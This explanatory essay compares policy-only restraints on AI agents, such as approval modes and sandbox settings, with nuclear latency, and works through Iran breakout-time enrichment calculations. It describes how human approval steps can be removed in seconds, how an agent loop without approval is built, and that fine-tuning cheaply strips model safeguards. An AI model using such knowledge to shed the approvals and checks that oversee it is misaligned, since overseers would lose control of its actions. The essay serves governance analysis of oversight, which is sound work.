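# How stable are policy-only restraints on AI capabilities that already exist?

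## Policy-only restraint and nuclear latency

A policy-only restraint is a rule, contract, setting or promise that limits the use of an existing capability, and whoever controls it can lift it by deciding to. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a person's computer. Its Manual mode is a small, everyday example of such a restraint, because the program stops for the user's approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, pressing Shift+Tab a few times switches a running session to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. One line in a settings file makes later sessions start in auto mode. The same language model can do the work in both modes.

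Anthropic has since changed the default as well. Ordinary sessions used to start in manual mode, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated 7 August, gave a week's notice that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

A technical restraint is built into a system, its hardware or its materials, and removing it takes work and time. Whether a limit is technical or policy-only can depend on whom it is meant to restrain. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox, where the computer's operating system restricts what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox alongside an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. The sandbox is a technical limit for the agent but only a setting for the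 user, who can choose a documented "full access" configuration that removes the sandbox and sets approvals to "never". A machine with no network hardware would prevent both the agent and the user from connecting it to a network.

Policy-only restraints take four main forms. A user setting such as Manual mode is the weakest, because the person it restrains can usually turn it off unless an employer's administrator has locked it. Developer terms are contracts in which an AI company forbids its customers certain uses, but the company can rewrite them and a customer can break them. Government doctrine binds a state's own officials, for instance by requiring a commander's approval before a weapon fires, and the same government can withdraw it. The fourth form is agreements between states, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, collect several that left the underlying capability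 in place. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, though both countries kept the means to do so. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted manoeuvres, such as operating at close quarters, but not the ships themselves. Klyman and Piliero count this as a strength, since a rule about behaviour can outlive a change of equipment. However, a party that decides to break such a rule still has the equipment to do it.

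All four forms depend on a distinction between what an AI system can do and its autonomy, which is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. An agent that scores well on tests still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate capability and permission on separate scales. They compare the agent to an employee who is able to do a job but must still get approval first. They place advanced coding agents at the fourth of five capability levels, but expect most real applications to run at the lowest three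 levels of permission. The term "deployment overhang", from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), refers to the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy that people give them.

### Fissile material and the treaty

For decades, some states have had a more dangerous kind of overhang, in that they could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have promised not to.

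Such a state differs from the rest in having access to fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by slow neutrons and which can sustain a chain reaction. In practice, bombs use either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). A typical power reactor needs 3.5 to 5 per cent. Uranium is called highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is usually at least 90 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment, the process that raises this share, is difficult and expensive because the isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties, so a plant has to separate atoms that differ only slightly in mass.

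Plutonium forms inside a reactor when neutrons strike uranium, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

Bunn (2021) points out in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* that more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went into producing the bomb material. With enough of it, Bunn adds, most states could make at least a crude bomb. Enriching natural uranium to 4.5 per cent for power reactors takes about two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent for bombs. A power reactor also needs tens of tons of fuel, while a bomb needs kilograms or tens of kilograms of material. Any state with an enrichment or reprocessing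 plant therefore has the technology and know-how to produce bomb material whenever it chooses.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, governments keep that choice but promise restraint. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party, including the states that already had the bomb, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

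The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans building a weapon but does not forbid enrichment, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it is silent on key steps towards a weapon. In their 1977 study *Swords from Plowshares*, Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that states could go on "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it" (quoted in Sagan 2010, *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*). The treaty also allows members to withdraw, and this remains a real possibility. Its 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*), and Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes a government at war with the United States and at a crossroads over whether to remain a member.

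Nuclear latency is the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having built them. A state can have this ability without wanting the weapons. Japan both enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel, and RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) uses it as the standard example of a latent state that has stayed unarmed. Hedging is narrower, because a hedging state deliberately keeps the option to abandon its restraint quickly while still observing it. Breakout is abandoning the restraint, openly or in secret, to obtain the withheld capability. Bunn uses "breakout" only for the open kind, in which a government throws out the inspectors and starts producing bomb material, and uses "sneakout" for secret plants that draw on experience from the declared ones.

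### How loosely people have used "capable"

If latency is a matter of degree, it has to be measured, and attempts to do so have a poor record. Sagan traces one much-repeated number to a September 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. ElBaradei added the condition "if they have the required fissile material", but others soon dropped it. By 2005 Greenpeace was attributing to him the view that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. In 2007 the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability".

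Political scientists used more elaborate methods but did little better. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study scored countries on a set of industrial and technical indicators, using proxies because it had no direct measure of their engineers' ability. A country was credited with nuclear engineering expertise if it had run a research reactor for three years. It was credited with skill in explosives and electronics if it made cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and televisions. Thirty-four states met the criteria for 1982. Richard Stoll updated the data, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market, and counted 48 for 1992.

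Sagan objects that such scores leave out fissile material, which every bomb needs. North Korea failed Stoll's test for 1992, although by then it had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor. A later data set by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. South Africa was rated as lacking the full capability, although it had built and dismantled six bombs and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

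Sagan argues that these authors confused self-sufficiency, which is how far a state could get in the long run without outside help, with latency, which is how quickly it could have a weapon from its current position if it chose to. He thinks even latency is hard to capture in a single score, because two states at the same technical threshold may need very different lengths of time, depending on their politics, their organisations and the kind of arsenal they want.

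The same mistake is easy to make with AI. "This model could act autonomously" may mean that it finishes long tasks in a test, or that a company has already connected it to the accounts and tools it would need and only the requirement for a person's approval prevents it from acting. Only the second case involves a policy-only restraint whose durability is worth assessing.

### Four questions

The assessment asks how fast, how visible, how answerable and how tempting a breakout would be.

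Speed comes first because it is the easiest to confuse with ability. Its measure is breakout time, which runs from the decision to break out until the withheld capability is usable. Visibility concerns detection time, from the start of the breakout until others have convincing evidence of it. Verification, meaning checks by outsiders that the restraint still holds, is an attempt to shorten that time. Whether a breakout is answerable depends on the response window: the time others have to discover and answer it before it gives a lasting advantage. For outsiders to be able to do anything useful,

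detection time + time needed to act ≤ response window.

The response window can be longer than the breakout time. A state with one crude bomb does not yet have an arsenal, and a company that switches off its approval prompts does not gain an unassailable lead within hours. A breakout time near zero is therefore alarming but not decisive. It rules out stopping the breakout before the capability is usable, so any response has to work afterwards.

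If the sum on the left is too large, outsiders cannot prevent the advantage, and the restraint depends on the fourth question, which is whether its holder gains more by keeping the restraint than by dropping it. Avoiding penalties counts as a gain from keeping it, even if those penalties would come too late to undo the breakout.

The four answers also affect one another. Sagan notes that high latency can itself raise demand for a bomb, because advocates of a bomb can argue that getting one would be easy, and because a leader who expects only a short time in office could still finish building one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models a pause in frontier AI using similar factors: secret advances, costly monitoring, a response window and the gains from cooperating. In that model, two rivals can sustain a pause when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than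 either of them gains from cooperating.

### Where the comparison is weak

A state with nuclear latency still has to build a weapon. *Swords from Plowshares* counted four steps for a country that already has fissile material: converting it to metal, designing a weapon, fabricating it, and preparing and conducting a test. Each step takes people, sites and time, and each could reveal the project. Claude Code in Manual mode has no such steps left. The closest nuclear comparison may be a no-first-use pledge, which a government with finished weapons can abandon in one speech. Latency better describes AI systems that still need some work before they can run on their own, such as an agent that has not yet been connected to the payment system it would operate.

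Software is also easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero observe that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on data they choose. A developer's promise does not bind the people who hold copies, and there may be thousands of them. By contrast, Bunn notes that only a few states without nuclear weapons have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

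The most important difference is probably economic. AI autonomy is useful in everyday work, while a bomb in storage earns nothing and a government can go decades without missing it. Anthropic reports that, among the business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). The figure is the company's own and the users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may reflect who they are. But even a much smaller daily gain is a constant reason to drop the restraint, and most nuclear-latent states have no comparable incentive.

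### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

These weaknesses are part of a wider debate about whether nuclear history offers useful lessons for AI governance. The fullest survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), reviews 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The survey has no separate category for states that could build nuclear weapons but have not.

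Hatz reports the standard objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: AI is software rather than a physical technology, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of locking in American dominance. It also makes radical proposals possible to discuss, since serious people once put them to presidents and prime ministers. Hatz also counts it as a lesson if we find that some nuclear policy would fail for AI.

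This defence is reasonable, but Hatz selected works by people who already considered the nuclear case instructive. The review can therefore show how people use the analogy, but not that they reason better with it than without it.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes the opposing case. It describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The commentary also stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology whose strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. It recommends modeling AI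 governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead.

This is a strong argument against an "IAEA for AI" that would stop models from spreading, but a weaker one against the use of latency. The commentary mainly criticises the control of supply, whereas a policy-only restraint applies to a party that already has the capability, and the open question is whether that party will keep declining to use it. Klyman and Piliero, who are themselves sceptical of the analogy, leave room for this case when they argue that states can constrain behaviour even where they cannot contain a technology. It is as sensible to ask "How long would it take?" about a permission setting as about a centrifuge plant, even if the answers differ.

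The commentary's point about degrees still holds despite this defence. Breakout, as nuclear analysts use the word, has a fairly clear end point, which is a weapon or the material for one. But an AI system's autonomy can grow one permission at a time, without any step that anyone would call a breach, so outsiders who want to detect a breakout first have to agree on what would count as one.

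## Calculating breakout time for a nuclear programme

Breakout time for a nuclear programme is usually defined as the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). This definition excludes the time needed to build the weapon.

For uranium, the estimate depends on how much material counts as enough for a weapon, how much work it takes to enrich it, how many centrifuges the state has and how productive they are, and how much uranium it has already enriched. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect them in chains called cascades.

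### How much is enough

Breakout time is usually measured to the point at which a state has one IAEA "significant quantity" of nuclear material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the agency's definition of this as roughly the amount with which a state's ability to make a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment.

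This figure is a convention, and some experts think it is far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should cut it to about an eighth. The Arms Control Association says established nuclear powers have built warheads with less, but expects that an inexperienced state such as Iran would need the full amount or more.

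### Separative work

An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here F is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, P the mass of the product and W the mass of the waste, all in kilograms. The lowercase letters f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The separative work S is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what enters it.

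Enrichment conserves uranium, so the mass of feed equals the mass of product plus waste, F = P + W. The uranium-235 must also balance, so F = P(p − w)/(f − w), where f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste. The operator can choose w, and a lower w saves feed but requires more separative work.

Suppose a state starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235), wants 27.78 kg at 90 per cent and leaves the waste at 0.3 per cent. It needs about 6,060 kg of feed, and the work is

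S = 27.78 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

Leaving 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in the waste would reduce the enrichment work to about 4,730 SWU but require a third more uranium. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, uses a round figure of 5,000 SWU.

Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. The table shows 25 kg of uranium-235 at successive levels of enrichment, assuming the waste always contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

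| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work so far | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 3,516 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The second column shows why. Enriching uranium to weapons grade means removing nearly 3.5 tonnes of uranium-238, and all but about 100 kg of that is gone by the time enrichment reaches 20 per cent. Published estimates of the share of the effort needed to reach 20 per cent vary slightly with the assumptions. The Arms Control Association puts it at about 90 per cent, while Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, gives 85 per cent in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*.

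Dividing the work by the output of the machines gives the time:

breakout time = S / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year) + time to set up.

Iran's oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, has produced 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute, whose *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives 3 to 5 for two later models, the IR-2m and IR-4. In 2015 Iran had about 9,000 IR-1s running. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have needed six to seven months to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months. It also calculates that the same machines would have needed 10.7 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station, so a plant much too small to supply a power reactor can still be big enough to make material for a bomb.

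### How the 2015 agreement was meant to buy a year

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) was a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran made the agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to push Iran's breakout time to one year and hold it there for at least a decade.

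They could have reached that figure in several ways, because more centrifuges can offset a smaller uranium stock, and vice versa. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the limits they chose. For ten years, Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich with 5,060 of them. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and could not enrich beyond 3.67 per cent.

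Before the talks, Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and enough uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent for about six bombs. If it fed that uranium back into the centrifuges and left the waste at the natural enrichment level, it would need only about 1,460 separative work units (SWU) for one significant quantity.

The stockpile limit removed most of this head start. Uranium hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg of the gas holds about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching all of it to 90 per cent takes about 350 SWU but yields only 6.7 kg, a quarter of what is needed. The other 21 kg would have to come from natural uranium, which would take about 4,060 SWU. The total is about 4,400 SWU, three times as much as before.

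The next table combines the two limits. The first figure in each range is based on an output of 1 SWU per machine per year, and the second on 0.75. Neither includes setup time.

| | 10,000 IR-1s | 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Ample stock at 3.67% | 1.7 to 2.3 months | 3.5 to 4.6 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5.3 to 7.1 months | 10.5 to 14 months |

It took both limits together to produce a breakout time of a year. The calculated times are close to the official estimates, which the Arms Control Association reports as two to three months before the agreement and about twelve months under it. Defense One describes the earlier figure as a matter of weeks, possibly because in 2013 Iran also had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent. That was nearly enough for a bomb, and 10,000 IR-1s could have finished enriching it in about two weeks.

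Critics disputed the assumptions more than the arithmetic. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would break out with 5,060 centrifuges while roughly 14,000 others sat in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts that Iran would use them but points out that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes a long time, and that carelessly installed machines tend to break. With all 19,000 running, producing the 4,400 SWU would take about three to four months. Much of the promised year therefore depended on how fast Iranian technicians could install the stored centrifuges. Heinonen, who allowed for installation, estimated under half a year for a similar number of centrifuges.

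The amount of material a bomb is assumed to need matters even more. If a bomb needed only an eighth of the significant quantity, Iran could have made the material entirely from its permitted stock. That would have taken about 180 SWU, or some two weeks with the permitted centrifuges. So under the agreement, breakout would have taken a year only for a state that needs the full significant quantity, about 25 kg.

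The one-year breakout time was also temporary. Iran's own plan allowed it to expand centrifuge manufacturing after year eight and to add more advanced cascades in years 11 to 13, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group that studies nuclear programmes. After that, Iran apparently faced no limit on building and deploying advanced centrifuges. Still, the agreement's design provided a delay that a bare promise cannot. Iran could renounce the agreement in a day, but it would then have had to install centrifuges and accumulate uranium before its breakout time fell very far.

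### The same calculation in June 2025

A decade later Iran's starting point was very different. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level.

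A state with this much 60 per cent uranium can afford to be wasteful. If it leaves the waste at 20 per cent, it needs about 49 kg of feed for one significant quantity, and the work is

S = 27.78 × 1.758 + 20.83 × 0.832 − 48.61 × 0.081 ≈ 62 SWU.

That is just over 1 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges permitted under the JCPOA could do that work in about five or six days. The whole stock would provide material for nine bombs by this wasteful method. It was enough for ten by the IAEA's measure, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

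Iran also had far more capacity than the JCPOA allowed. According to Iran International, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges, some 14,700 of them advanced. In theory such a plant could do 62 SWU in less than a day, but operators would need longer than that to reconnect the cascades and move the gas. When so little enrichment work remains, most of the breakout time is set-up time, which simple estimates leave out.

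The 60 per cent stock also makes a secret plant more dangerous. Defense One notes that breakout would take much longer if Iran used only undeclared sites and materials. Two hundred advanced centrifuges would need five to nine years if they started with natural uranium, but only 23 to 38 days if they started with 49 kg of uranium at 60 per cent.

### What happened to the agreement

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was keeping to the limits. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, still put breakout time at about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits that May, starting with the size of its stockpile, and in July it passed the 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment. JINSA, a pro-Israel think tank that had opposed the agreement, judged in *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) that the larger stockpile alone would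 shorten breakout time "steadily and significantly, but not precipitously". Higher enrichment would shorten it faster.

By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Iran notified the IAEA before each step and said it would reverse them all if it got the promised sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association interpreted this as bargaining rather than a rush to build a bomb.

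Inspectors then became less able to monitor the programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives them wider access, and the IAEA has not visited the country's centrifuge workshops since. In June 2022 Iran removed the JCPOA surveillance equipment, and IAEA (2025) describes the resulting gap in the agency's knowledge of centrifuge production as impossible to repair.

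Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Satellite images showed very significant damage at Fordow and extensive damage to the underground halls at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. That autumn, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States noted in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that the UN Security Council had reimposed six earlier resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment. An agreement on restarting inspections, reached in Cairo in September, lasted until November.

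The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, American officials read journalists a draft memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution undoes separative work. If Iran diluted the stock to 3.67 per cent, for example, the work remaining for one bomb would rise from about 62 SWU to about 1,460. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was still no lasting settlement. That month the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the country would "not remove a single atom" of the material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

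Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. The IAEA cannot verify the size or whereabouts of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges or whether Iran has stopped enriching. The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for the day the first strikes began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images later showed regular traffic near the entrance. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

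Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The inspectors' only recent access has been to the Bushehr power station in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

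### Does breakout time measure the right thing?

After producing enough material for a bomb, a country still has to build the weapon. Former American officials have said that these remaining steps could take Iran about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that a single untested weapon would be a poor deterrent, so a government prepared to face the consequences of breaking out would probably want several. Producing material for several takes longer and is easier to detect.

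*Nuclear Weapons Latency* tries to close this gap with a computer model that estimates how long a state would need to build a weapon it could deliver. The model treats the path to a bomb as a network of activities, each with its own uncertain duration, and produces a range of times. For South Korea, it estimates that acquiring either of two reprocessing technologies would shorten the time, and that commercial enrichment would shorten it most. A deliverable weapon is a better end point, but the model requires estimates for many steps that governments keep secret, and the simulation still begins after the decision to build a weapon.

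Unknown sites are a harder problem to fix, because a calculation can include only known centrifuges. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) raised this objection before the agreement was complete, saying there was little sign that the United States was demanding inspections intrusive enough to show that Iran had no significant stock of undeclared centrifuges. While the JCPOA's monitoring was in force, the possibility of undeclared centrifuges was a reason to treat the one-year figure as an upper estimate. With the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent unaccounted for, a small hidden plant could matter more than all the declared facilities.

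Breakout time also does not measure intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020 Iran's breakout time fell by half or more, yet the US State Department found no sign that Iran was working on a weapon or had decided to build one. The Arms Control Association worries that a short breakout estimate can make a bomb look inevitable and be used to justify military action, and that such action might persuade a government that it needs a bomb.

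Supporters of the JCPOA have a good reply. Breakout time is meant to measure how long other governments would have to respond if Iran began to produce material for a bomb, however likely that is. On this view, it also makes sense for the measure to end once Iran has enough material, because the later work is easier to hide and its progress is harder to measure. The slow decline in breakout time after 2019 supports them, because the limits gave other governments many months to see it shrinking.

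However, detection takes up part of the warning time, and the IAEA sets separate timeliness goals for it. If inspectors need a month to detect a breakout, a breakout time of a year leaves eleven months to respond, while a breakout that takes a week would be over before they detected it. JINSA warned in 2019 that, within a year of starting to enrich to nearly 20 per cent, Iran might be able to break out too quickly for inspectors to detect it. The argument from warning time therefore holds only while outsiders have a reliable account of the material and machines, which they no longer have for Iran.

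### Stating an estimate

Many disagreements about breakout time come from comparing estimates of different things. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* had to infer from public statements that even the official one-year figure referred to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium.

An assessor should therefore give the starting stock, the end point and the assumptions along with the number, so that readers can check the claim and see which part to change when new evidence arrives. "Iran is weeks away from a bomb" gives none of these. A usable version would be: "Starting with 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 200 advanced centrifuges that are already connected would need 23 to 38 days to produce weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, not counting detection, interruptions or the construction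 of a weapon."

For an AI system under a policy-only restraint, the starting stock consists of the tools, accounts and permissions it already has. The end point is a particular task it could complete without a person's approval, and the assumptions include who would have to cooperate to remove the restraint.

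## How quickly a restrained AI system can be made autonomous

"Breakout time" for AI can mean the time it takes to remove human approval from an existing model. This depends on settings, software and connections, and can take seconds. The term can also mean the time it takes to get from a model that the rules permit to a more dangerous one that they forbid, which depends on research, chips and training runs.

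Removing a restraint from an existing model and training a new one happen on different timescales, and confusing them leads to mistakes. A company can switch off its approval prompts immediately, even during a pause on training new models. A rule requiring approval also does not slow the training of a successor.

### From tool to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent of it, someone has to write a program around it, often called a wrapper or scaffold, that carries out the actions its text requests. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial from early 2026, builds one from scratch. The programmer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs. The wrapper then runs a loop like this:

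```
repeat:
    send the whole conversation to the model
    if the reply requests no tool: show it to the user and stop
    run the requested tool
    add the request and the result to the conversation
```

The wrapper has to send the whole conversation each time because the model keeps no memory between calls. In the tutorial, the loop and the code that calls the tools take fewer than 40 lines of JavaScript, plus a few small helper files. Adding a tool means adding an entry to one of those files. The model, Mistral Small, runs on the programmer's own computer, so no outside company can cut off access, as the provider of a hosted model could.

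The tutorial's loop runs tools without human approval. A developer would have to add an approval step, which would be one more line just before the tool runs, and could delete it just as easily.

A working loop does not by itself make a competent agent. In the tutorial's example, the model had one tool that read a room's temperature and another that turned on the heat. It used both correctly when the prompt told it to "use the right tool". Without that hint, it read the temperature and then replied that it could not control physical devices. In another run, it turned on the heat, received an empty result and then denied having any tools. The tutorial attributes these failures to the model's small size. The tools were also fake. The thermometer always returned 25 degrees, and the heating tool only returned a sentence. Even with a better model, someone would have to connect a real heating system.

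The table lists five steps from a chat model to an organisation that lets AI act alone. The figures for changing a permission come from Anthropic's documents. The rest are rough estimates, and the last three rows are the least certain.

| Step | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a permission | Seconds for a user; a week's notice for Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 | Almost none |
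| Running the model in a loop with tools | Hours for a competent programmer | A computer, if the model is free to download |
| Connecting accounts or equipment | Minutes for a personal account; weeks or months for a company's payment system or machinery | Staff time, security checks, installation |
| Further training for long tasks | None if the model can already do them; otherwise weeks or months | Chips, specialists and practice tasks |
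| Reorganising work around the agent | Months or years | Retraining staff and reassigning responsibility |

How long it takes to connect an agent depends mainly on who else has to agree. People can give an agent access to their own email in minutes, but a bank or a company's security department can delay or refuse access.

Further training matters because small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. If Anthropic is right that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, developers have already done much of this training for coding agents.

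Reorganisation is probably the slowest step, because a firm whose staff check every action has built its jobs and lines of responsibility around those checks. But firms need to reorganise mainly to get the full economic benefit. A company that wanted an agent to pay invoices unattended for one weekend could do so without reorganising.

An estimate for a particular system should therefore count only the steps that remain. Switching Claude Code out of Manual mode takes seconds, but making an agent autonomous when it still needs access to a payment system could take perhaps weeks. A company that finishes the slow steps while keeping its approval rule can later make the system autonomous immediately by dropping the rule. Similarly, Iran had little enrichment left to do for a weapon once it held uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

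### A nuclear promise that took seconds to reverse

In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, a nuclear restraint that could be reversed about as quickly as a permission setting. In the Moscow Declaration of 14 January, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May. After that, according to the text in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

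The missiles stayed ready to fire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American types held no target data. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the United States gave it targets in the open ocean.

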